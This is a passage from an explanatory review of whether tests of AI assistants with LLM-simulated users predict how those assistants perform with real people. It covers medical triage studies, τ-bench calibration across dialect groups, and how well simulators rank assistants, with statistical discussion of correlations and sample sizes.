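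Developers can't make up for this by using many simulators either. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt when simulators agree, but simulators can share a fault. Most of the general-purpose simulators in their study made the assistant look better than it was with people, and an average over all of them would also have been too high.

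## Do simulated results predict success with people on the same tasks?

Comparing how people and simulators behave can suggest that a simulated score is too high, but it can't show by how much. Measuring the error requires having people attempt the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did. Two other teams published such comparisons in 2026, one on medical advice and one on τ-bench's online shop. Both found that simulated results poorly predicted results with people.

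### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on whether the right level of care was self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case might involve. The scenarios included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*).

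Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions that led to the choice. Three randomly assigned groups could each talk to one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

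Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions directly. In another experiment, GPT-4o took the participant's place and consulted each of the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, average of three | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model's help, average of three | 60.7% | 57.3% |
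| Person with a model's help | below 34.5% with every model | below 44.2% with every model |

For naming conditions, the score in simulated conversations was roughly halfway between the models' own score and the score with people. The simulated conversations were no closer than the models' own score to the result with people for the level of care.

People in the control group, who had no model, chose the right level of care about as often as people with one. They were more likely to name a relevant condition (odds ratio 1.76, 95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), but still did so less than half the time. A developer who compared that rate with the simulated patients' 60.7 percent would have wrongly concluded that the models help people identify their conditions. A stricter comparison would need simulated patients with no assistant, but such a group would make little sense here because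 GPT-4o can name a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time by itself.

### Hard and easy scenarios

A simulated score that is too high on average could still show a developer which cases people will find difficult. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model, with one point per scenario:

$$\text{success with people} = a + b \times \text{success with simulated patients}$$

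A slope *b* of 1 means that people succeed 10 percentage points more often in a scenario where simulated patients succeed 10 points more often, while a slope of 0 means that the simulated result doesn't help predict how often people will succeed.

| Assistant | Slope for level of care (95% interval) | Slope for naming conditions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
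| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Bean and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with each model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the correct level of care or none did. The slope is therefore close to the difference between two averages. With GPT-4o, people chose correctly about 33 percentage points more often in scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed.

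Such all-or-nothing results produce a low slope even when the simulation sorts the scenarios correctly. Suppose people succeed 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time in three scenarios where simulated patients always fail, and 60 and 70 percent of the time in two where simulated patients always succeed. The simulation perfectly separates the hard scenarios from the easy ones, but the slope is only 0.35. The estimates of 0.20 to 0.33 are therefore compatible with a simulation that roughly identifies which decisions are hard, though the interval for Command R+ includes zero and the one for Llama 3 reaches it.

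For naming conditions, the simulated results seem to have been no help in predicting which cases people would find difficult. That is surprising, because we would expect the same illnesses to be hard to recognise for both simulated patients and people. But each line is fitted to only ten points, and the intervals are wide; with GPT-4o, the true slope could be as high as 0.33. The data rule out a close relationship between the two success rates but not a weak one.

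### Where people lost the answer

The transcripts show that one reason people gave wrong answers, even when the model could give the right one, is that they often left out information it needed. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. In conversations with people, GPT-4o named one in 65.7 percent of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0 percent and Command R+ in 73.2 percent. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those.

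The models also reacted unpredictably to what people did tell them. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Participants then often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. Even with the best of the three models, fewer than 34.5 percent of final answers contained a relevant condition, so participants named no relevant condition in at least nearly half of the conversations where a model had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

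A simulated patient has advantages at both points. It has the whole case description in its prompt and can repeat any part of it on request. It can also recognise a good suggestion more easily, because GPT-4o still has medical knowledge when told it has none. It is unclear how much each advantage added to the simulated score.

The same thing happens in programming. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a session in which a real user complained that a display was "just like not updating". When the session was replayed with a simulated user, the simulator told the coding agent which function calls to correct. This simulator included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. An agent that needs such help could pass the simulated test but fail with a customer who can only describe what is on the screen.

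### How far the medical result reaches

Bean and colleagues preregistered the design and analysis of the human experiment, but they added the simulated patients afterwards. They ran only 300 simulated conversations, ten for each scenario and model, compared with about 60 human conversations for each. GPT-4o played every patient from a single prompt, adapted from earlier research. The prompt told it to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms, but did not tell it to forget or leave out anything. The experiment is therefore evidence about a simple and common type of simulated patient, and other types might predict people's results better.

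The human participants weren't ill either. They had the written scenario in front of them, which may have made symptoms easier to report than they are for someone who has to notice them first. But a person with real chest pain has more reason to read the answer carefully. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk.

The researchers recommend that developers test medical assistants with people before release, and the University of Oxford compares such tests to clinical trials of new drugs. This advice doesn't depend on the small simulated experiment, because the comparison with the control group was enough to show that these models weren't helping people.

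### Calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues did the equivalent comparison on τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. To choose tasks, they ran all 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as the customer too, and sorted them into six levels by number of successes, from none to five. They took three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and removed names and hints about personality. Yusuf Rossi, for example, became "User b63" and was no longer described as detail-oriented. In their version of his task, he would rather exchange only the thermostat if the shop doesn't have the right keyboard. The assistant succeeded at this task in four of five simulated runs.

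People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers. Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets of results with the calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here *M* is the number of difficulty levels (six), the two *s* terms are the assistant's success rates at level *i* with people and with simulated users, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the share of human attempts at that level. The bars give the size of each gap, regardless of direction. A value of 0 would mean the success rates matched at every level.

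For the American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. If every level of simulated success counted equally, these two gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points would account for 8.6 of the 15.1 points.

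The overall averages are much closer. The average simulated success rate was 50 percent, because the tasks were spread evenly over the levels, and the average with American participants was 45.2 percent. Those averages differ by about five points, but the simulation was typically wrong by three times as much at any given level. It was too pessimistic about the hardest tasks and too optimistic about others, so the errors partly cancelled out in the average.

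Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were selected. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20 percent with simulated users, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The level with no successes therefore probably includes tasks on which the assistant was just unlucky and would have done better with new simulated users too. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap at 60 percent. GPT-4o succeeded 67.8 percent of the time with simulated users across all 115 tasks, so rerunning the tasks at the 60 percent level would probably have given a result slightly above 60 percent, not far below it. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change its result a lot.

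Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5 percent of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0 and 62.2 percent respectively. Developers who study failed simulated conversations will therefore see too few of the misunderstandings that most often cause failures with real customers. The assistant may still be at fault in failures blamed on the user, as the case of Rossi's thermostat shows.

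### Which model plays the customer

Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with four different simulated customers, and GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer.

| Simulated customer | Assistant's success rate (mean ± standard deviation of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
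| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

Nothing about the assistant had changed, so a developer who switched to a newer simulator between two versions of a product could mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in the product. The table can't show which simulated customer is the most realistic, because people attempted only 18 of these tasks. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, but Seshadri and colleagues point out that it may also have seen the tasks during training.

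### Differences between groups of users

The American participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people in each of three age bands for each dialect, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. The participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34.

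| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two American groups was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among the oldest participants, at 52.1 against 33.4 percent, though the second figure comes from the group of 22. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

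It isn't clear why the assistant served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse. It took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0 percent of their conversations, compared with 25.2 percent of the other group's. But the two groups' messages were about the same in length and in the number of polite words and questions. A developer who used these measures to check whether a simulator resembled both groups would have found almost no difference between the groups. Since they differed in race as well as dialect, the gap may also have causes other than language.

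A simulated score for a task is a single number, so if two groups of people succeed at different rates on that task, the score must be wrong for at least one of them. In this study, the simulated average of 50 percent was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Surrogates in medicine have the same limitation. For example, progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate in colorectal cancer when the treatments available after progression changed. Likewise, customers who are used to chatbots may rephrase their request after an unclear answer, while others give up. A simulator that always rephrases may then predict results for the experienced customers but mislead developers about the rest.

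An average over all users can hide such an error if the badly served group is small. Suppose 90 percent of a shop's customers had the success rate of the first American group and 10 percent had that of the second. The overall rate would be 0.9 × 50.6 + 0.1 × 39.4 = 49.5 percent, only half a point below the simulated 50 percent. A validation study that reported only this average would make the simulation look excellent. Pooling the groups can also shrink the calibration error, because at any difficulty level one group's success rate may be above the simulated rate and another's below it, so that the differences cancel.

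Seshadri and colleagues tried two changes to the simulator's prompt. When they told the simulator to use polite words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans. It rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. They also gave the simulated customer a local name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indians, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and left it almost unchanged for Nigerians.

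These changes are hard to interpret because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into levels again after each one. Of the 18 tasks, 11 fell at different levels with the politer simulator than with the less polite one, but with only five runs per task, many would have moved if the same simulator had been run again. Still, the results give no reason to think that one prompt would suit every group.

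### Simulated patients who hold back or mislead

A simulated patient that forgets, hides or misreports things might predict people's results better than the one Bean and colleagues used. Several teams have built such patients, which make the task harder.

In the most detailed of these experiments, *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 played patients in 85 cases from practice exams for doctors. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned the patient and then gave a diagnosis. Each case had its own script for each kind of difficult behaviour. In one script, a man with a harmless form of vertigo holds back nine of 15 facts until the doctor asks directly, explains why it matters and reassures him.

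| Simulated patient | Correct diagnoses, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% |
| Vague | 79.5% |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% |
| Fabricates or distorts facts | 56.5% |
| Withholds and fabricates | 40.2% |

Vague answers did not lower scores on average, but withholding facts lowered them by 9.9 points and fabricating facts by 22.4. According to Luo and colleagues, fabrication did more harm because a doctor's persistent questions can bring out a hidden fact but don't correct a false one. In the vertigo case, all five models found the right diagnosis when the patient only withheld facts or only fabricated them. When he did both, four diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply.

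Lower scores aren't necessarily better forecasts. Luo and colleagues did not test real people for comparison, and the accuracy their results would predict for real patients depends on how common each behavior is. If half of patients are cooperative, 40 percent withhold facts and 10 percent fabricate them, the table implies an accuracy of about 73 percent. If only 20 percent are cooperative and 40 percent fabricate, it implies 66 percent. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60 to 81 percent of patients admitted withholding relevant information from clinicians, but that doesn't establish how much patients withhold in a single consultation, or from a chatbot. A developer who already had the human results could adjust the mixture of behaviors to match almost any of them. A fair test would fix the mixture first and then compare the forecast with people's results on new cases.

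*MedDialBench* also covers only one of the two breakdowns Bean and colleagues found, which is missing information from the patient. It scores the model's diagnosis, so the patient never has to choose among several suggestions or decide whether to call an ambulance. In the human study, failures at that step reduced success at least as much as missing information did. A simulated patient who withholds facts but always accepts a correct diagnosis would still make an assistant look more useful than it is.

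*The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) added realistic behaviours one after another to simulated patients who consulted GPT-4o-mini. The model's diagnoses became less accurate and it uncovered less of the relevant information, but its ratings for coherence, clarity and empathy improved when the patients spoke unclearly or emotionally. Making simulated patients more realistic can therefore lower some scores and raise others, and a developer who reported only the ratings would have reported an improvement.

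Researchers usually check simulated patients by asking whether they seem realistic. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared a vaguer simulated patient with a standard one in 41 dialogues. They preferred the vaguer one in 46.3 percent of cases and the standard one in 24.4 percent, but overall they agreed with each other little more than expected by chance. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with human actors in respiratory cases. The simulated patients reproduced the clinical content well but differed from the actors in style and in how they expressed emotion. Neither comparison tested whether results with simulated patients predict results with real ones.

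*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that strategies an assistant learned from impatient simulated users also worked with people. The people still behaved differently from the simulated users and answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. They may have stopped once they felt they had said enough, whereas the simulated users' patience didn't depend on what they had already communicated. This is some indirect evidence that a change that helps simulated users can also help people, even when the simulation is imperfect, but it doesn't show that the simulated success rate accurately predicts the human one.

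### Human studies with newer assistants

The three models in the medical study are now more than two years old, and newer ones may handle people better. In *MedDialBench*, for example, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 questioned cooperative patients for 17 or 18 turns on average, which could recover some of the information people leave out. Studies with people are needed to find out whether they would answer that many questions and then act on the advice. Zhou and colleagues used a more recent assistant, GPT-5.2, but for shopping and air travel. No one seems to have published a comparison of people and simulated patients on the same medical cases with a model from 2026.

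Much of the recent medical evidence doesn't involve a patient. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases in 16 variants each. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the product recommended care that was not urgent enough. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect normal use, because the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context. Conversation might improve the advice, but in Bean and colleagues' study the models did worse with people than with the full written case.

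*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. Most of their evidence was what people said about chatbots and how they used them, along with checks of the chatbots' answers. Few results covered what people did after receiving advice.

A study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026 tested Google's chatbot with real patients who had their own complaints. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the physicians who watched every conversation never had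 to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The study had no comparison group, so its results can't show whether the patients were better off, or whether simulated patients with the same complaints would have led to the same diagnoses.

A much larger trial could help answer the second question. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared AI assistance with an ordinary internet search on written cases. It ended in July 2025, but its results don't appear to have been published. Once they are, researchers could give the same cases to simulated patients, including some who withhold facts or ignore good advice, and see which ones produce results closest to those of the human participants.

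## Do simulated users pick the better assistant?

A developer choosing between assistants needs simulated scores that rank them correctly, even if the scores themselves are wrong. The table gives invented success rates for four assistants.

| Assistant | With people | With simulator 1 | With simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| B | 54% | 69% | 58% |
| C | 58% | 73% | 54% |
| D | 62% | 77% | 50% |
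| Average | 56% | 71% | 56% |

Simulator 1 adds 15 points to every assistant's score, so it ranks the four perfectly. Simulator 2 gets the average score exactly right, and its typical error for a single assistant is 8 points, about half that of Simulator 1. But it ranks the assistants in reverse order, and a developer who relied on it would release the worst one.

A study that tests only one assistant can't show whether simulated users would choose the same assistant as people. Zhou and colleagues had people talk only to GPT-5.2, and Seshadri and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so both studies have this limitation. To find out, researchers have to test several assistants with both kinds of user and check whether differences between the assistants' simulated scores predict differences with people (the assistant-level association).

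### SimulatorArena

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tested this with nine assistants, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to two small Phi-3 models. They paid 107 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to hold 909 conversations. In 450 of them, the person chose a fairly hard maths problem and worked on it with the assistant as tutor. In the other 459, the person wrote a letter or email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing with the assistant's help. After each conversation, the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10 and either submitted a solution to the maths problem or rated the finished document.

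GPT-4o then took each person's place in a new conversation with the same assistant about the same problem or document. GPT-4o also rated the assistant on the same scale, in a separate role. The plain version of the simulator was given the task and reasoned before each message. When playing a maths student, it wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people.

To make a simulated user more like a particular person, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o read that person's conversation and write a profile. A profile could cover what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they dealt with the assistant, such as how often they asked for clarification. For tutoring, the simulator worked best when the profile covered only how the person dealt with the assistant and messages were cut to 24 words. For writing, the full profile worked best. A tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a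 person and 9 cents with this simulator.

The main results are rank correlations between simulated and human ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the automatic rating rather than the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the conversations that people had held, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the person with a simulator reduced agreement only slightly further in tutoring, but more in writing.

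### From 27 groups to nine assistants

Dou and colleagues calculated these correlations over 27 groups of conversations, not over the nine assistants. They divided each assistant's conversations into three groups, by difficulty of the problem or type of document, and averaged the ratings in each group. They used groups because single conversations are noisy and nine averages give little detail. But a correlation over such groups mixes differences between assistants with differences between tasks.

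Suppose people rate assistant A at 7.1 for stories, 8.1 for blog posts and 9.1 for letters, and rate assistant B 0.2 points lower for each. A simulator swaps the two assistants' ratings, so it picks the wrong assistant for every type of document. Across the six combinations of assistant and document type, its ratings still have a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings, because it correctly rates both assistants highest for letters and lowest for stories.

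The appendix to *SimulatorArena* also gives correlations over the nine assistants, including Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Nine assistants form 36 pairs, so we can convert τ into the number of pairs in the right order.

| Task and simulator | Rank correlation, 27 groups | Rank correlation, nine assistants | Pairs in the right order, out of 36 |
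|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, plain | 0.61 | 0.97 | 34 |
| Tutoring, with profile | 0.77 | 0.88 | 31 |
| Writing, plain | 0.55 | 0.22 | 21 |
| Writing, with profile | 0.70 | 0.37 | 23 |

For tutoring, even the plain simulator ranked the assistants almost exactly as people did, and adding the profile made the ranking slightly worse. The profile's improvement across the 27 groups must therefore have come from something other than ranking the tutors better. For writing, the profile helped a little, but the simulator still ordered only 23 pairs correctly, compared with the 18 expected by chance. A random ordering would do at least as well about 18 percent of the time.

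The writing result is probably poor because people rated most of the assistants about the same. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, while the two Phi-3 models had 7.45 and 5.92. Each average comes from 51 conversations, and people who used the same assistant for the same topic differed by more than one point in 42 percent of cases. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.3, almost as large as the 0.37-point range of the top seven. A second group of people might well have put those seven in a different order, so we can't count it against the simulator that it didn't reproduce the first group's order.

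The two weak models also greatly inflate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks. For writing with the full profile, it is 0.93. Squared, that is 0.87, which would pass the usual 0.7 convention for a trial-level R² in medicine. But a simulator that gave the two Phi-3 models the same ratings people did, and reversed the order of the other seven while keeping the same spacing, would have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.07 on the published averages. A developer could use it to rule out Phi-3 but would be misled when choosing among the other seven.

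Simulated users did better at ranking the finished documents. With the full profile, the rank correlation across nine assistants was 0.90, up from 0.57 with the plain simulator. The documents from the seven better assistants also had similar ratings, between 8.20 and 8.53, so the 0.90 correlation may be partly due to luck.

For tutoring, it also matters which assistant helps the most people reach the right answer. Phi-3 medium had the highest share of people who solved their problem, 79 percent, although people gave it the second-lowest rating. In a later run with simulated students, only 51 percent solved theirs with it. The two runs used different problems, and the human figure comes from just 33 conversations, after the researchers removed those that ended after one turn. Still, a developer who ranked tutors by the share of simulated students who solved their problem would have put Phi-3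 medium near the bottom. Dou and colleagues compare people's and simulated students' solutions only conversation by conversation, so they give no assistant-level correlation for this outcome.

### Information shared between the two sets of ratings

GPT-4o wrote each profile from the human conversation that the simulator was then supposed to match. If a poor tutor leaves a student confused and irritable, the profile may describe the student that way. The simulated student then starts out confused and irritable, and the tutor gets a low rating again, partly because information from the human conversation has leaked into the simulated one through the profile.

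*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* gives evidence that treating people's dissatisfaction with one agent as a permanent trait can distort a ranking of agents. Simulated users given this trait kept complaining to other agents even when the work met their requirements, and agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.06 on Kendall's τ.

The simulated students also worked on the same problems as the people, which can create a false association between the two sets of results, as shared patients do in cancer screening trials. People chose their own problems, so the nine tutors did not get the same ones, though Dou and colleagues balanced the levels of difficulty. A tutor that happened to get easier problems within a level had an advantage with both people and simulated students.

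The leak through profiles can't explain the best result, since the plain simulator had no profile and still ranked 34 of 36 pairs of tutors correctly. In writing, the leak could have helped the simulator, but its ranking was still poor. A developer testing a new assistant would have to take the profiles from people's conversations with older ones, as Dou and colleagues did when they used a fixed set of profiles to score 18 assistants, including GPT-5. For writing, 17 of the 18 got average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. No people rated the newer assistants, and the earlier results give little reason to trust an order based on such small differences.

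### The uncertainty with nine assistants

Even a perfect study of nine assistants would leave the correlation very uncertain. Statisticians usually get a rough interval for a correlation *r* over *n* assistants by transforming it to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With *r* = 0.7 and *n* = 9, *z* is 0.87 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95 percent interval for *z* runs from 0.07 to 1.67, which corresponds to correlations from 0.07 to 0.93, so the simulator could be nearly useless or excellent. For the profile-based simulator, the same method gives 0.53 to 0.98 for tutoring and −0.39 to 0.83 for writing. The plain simulator's correlation of 0.97 for tutoring has an interval from 0.85 to 0.99, and it is the only result from *SimulatorArena* that nine assistants are enough to support.

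The 27 groups don't solve this problem, because three groups that share an assistant also share its strengths and faults. We learn less from them about how simulators rank assistants than we would from three separate assistants. The 36 pairs aren't independent either, because each assistant appears in eight of them.

### Other tests with several assistants

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* also used nine assistants, but with real users building things like web apps and games for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of the user's reactions, for example as accepting the work or asking for a correction. An assistant's satisfaction score is the number of approvals minus the number of corrections and rejections, divided by the number of labelled reactions. The reference ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per assistant, and the test was whether six simulators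 could reproduce it on 351 other sessions.

The simulator taken from *SimulatorArena* ordered the most pairs correctly, 30 of 36 (τ = 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely, both as a group and individually, and had the best overall score, but it ordered only 26 pairs correctly (τ = 0.44). A random ordering would get at least 26 right about 6 percent of the time, and a difference of four pairs between two simulators could easily be chance. A single model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it has towards certain agents could have raised the agreement.

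*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared only four assistants but had far more people judge each one. In blind tests, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model and ranked them. One was the standard model, one received a description of the person, one was trained on many people's preferences, and one was trained that way and also adapted to the individual. GPT-4o, given a profile of each participant, then talked to the same four versions and ranked them. Overall, it put them in the same order as people did, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98.

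When GPT-4o instead ranked the assistants from the participants' own conversations, the correlation was higher, at 0.99, but it reversed people's order for the top two. People had rated those two only 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale, so the error isn't serious, but it shows that a ranking can correlate almost perfectly with people's and still put the wrong assistant first. With only four assistants, a correlation of 0.98 has a rough confidence interval from 0.33 to almost 1, and a random ranking would match people's exactly one time in 24.

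The simulated participants were much worse at predicting individuals. They chose the same favourite as the person they imitated in 32 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69 percent of trials. The simulated participants also ranked the assistant they saw first best in 45 percent of trials, and the one they saw last in only 7 percent. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking. If a developer had always shown the new version first, the bias would have made it look better.

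### Resemblance and ranking

In *SimulatorArena*, the simulated students that were hardest to tell from real ones were not the best at ranking assistants. These simulators had a profile of the person's writing style and a limit on message length. Their rank correlation over the 27 groups was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for simulated students that were easier to spot. This suggests that developers can't choose a simulator by how lifelike it is and skip the human ranking.

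*SimEval-IR* (2026) examines the same relationship for simulated users of search engines, with ten search systems. Simulators that were closer to real users in how far down the results they clicked tended to rank the systems better, but the correlation was only 0.43 in size. How well a simulator fooled a program trained to detect it was almost unrelated to how well it ranked the systems (0.09). *SimEval-IR* judged the simulators' rankings against one based on labels of which documents were relevant, so these figures don't show how well the simulators predict people's satisfaction.

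A simulator's behaviour can also look right while it favours one assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* reports a test in which a simulated user was told to excuse one agent's errors and respond to it more warmly, but otherwise to keep the same goal, requirements and style. The change altered the agents' scores and ranks. Three earlier sets of measures for judging simulators failed to detect it, but a direct comparison with the reference ranking did.

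### Assistants that are nearly equal

Developers usually compare a new version of an assistant with one that is nearly as good, and a high correlation across a wide range of assistants is weak evidence that a test can tell which of the two is better. *GAUGE* (2026) had a language model judge 25 agents on their conversations with simulated users. The model's ranking correlated at 0.94 with one based on automatic checks of whether the agents had completed the task. The model preferred the worse agent less than 1 percent of the time when two agents were far apart, but in 31 percent of pairs (95 percent interval 12 to 50) when they were nearly equal. The checks did not measure outcomes for real people, but there is no reason to expect close pairs to be easier to rank by those outcomes.

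A simulator's scores correlate more strongly with assistants' true success rates when those rates are more spread out. Suppose the simulator's score for each assistant is the true success rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is 10/√(10² + 3²), or 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, it falls to 0.55, even though the simulator is just as accurate.

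For this reason, a validation study should also report the error in the difference between two assistants. For the simulator above, that error has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a developer would need a simulated lead of more than 8 points to be reasonably confident that the leading assistant works better for real people. This minimum lead corresponds to the surrogate threshold effect in medicine.

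People can also reverse a small lead by behaving differently with different assistants. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) compares a test in which two models get the same mix of messages with a live test in which users adapt to the model they have. The two tests can disagree about the winner only if

$$d \times R > \text{lead on the same messages}$$

where *d* is the share of messages we would have to change to turn one model's mix into the other's, and *R* is the difference between one model's best and worst performance across types of message. Suppose a new assistant leads by 4 points on the same messages, and its success rate ranges from 40 percent on the hardest type to 90 percent on the easiest. The ranking can reverse only if more than 8 percent of messages change type, perhaps because people bring harder problems to an assistant that seems clever. With a lead of 20 points, more than 40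 percent would have to change. Simulated users who bring the same tasks to every assistant would miss such a shift.

### The size of a convincing test

The number of assistants determines how precisely a study can estimate the correlation.

| Assistants | Interval if the observed correlation is 0.7 | Interval if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.42 to 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
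| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

IQWiG's top grade requires an interval that starts at 0.85 or higher. A simulator with an observed correlation of 0.95 would need to be tested on about 15 assistants to meet that standard, and one with 0.90 would need about 86. None of the studies with people used more than nine. *AutoSim* (2026) tested a simulated search user on 12 systems and compared its ranking with one by the US standards institute NIST, which was based on relevance judgments. It found a τ of 0.66, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.90. When two more systems were added, the simulator ranked one system tenth of 14 that NIST had ranked third. That error would matter a great deal to the system's developer but barely affects the overall figure.

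About 25 assistants would be a reasonable minimum, if many are close in quality and differ in the ways developers' new versions do. Each would also need enough human conversations to make the human ranking reliable. If two assistants truly succeed with 60 and 65 percent of people, a study with 51 conversations per assistant would put the worse one ahead about 30 percent of the time. With 1,000 conversations each, this would happen about 1 percent of the time. Researchers can check the human ranking by splitting the conversations in half at random and comparing the rankings from the two halves, since no simulator can be expected to agree with people much better than people agree with each other.

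Dou and colleagues report that a human conversation costs $5.33 to $6.50. At that rate, testing 25 assistants with 1,000 conversations each would cost between $133,000 and $163,000. They spent about $10,000 on their own conversations.

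## Does the score capture what the person wanted?

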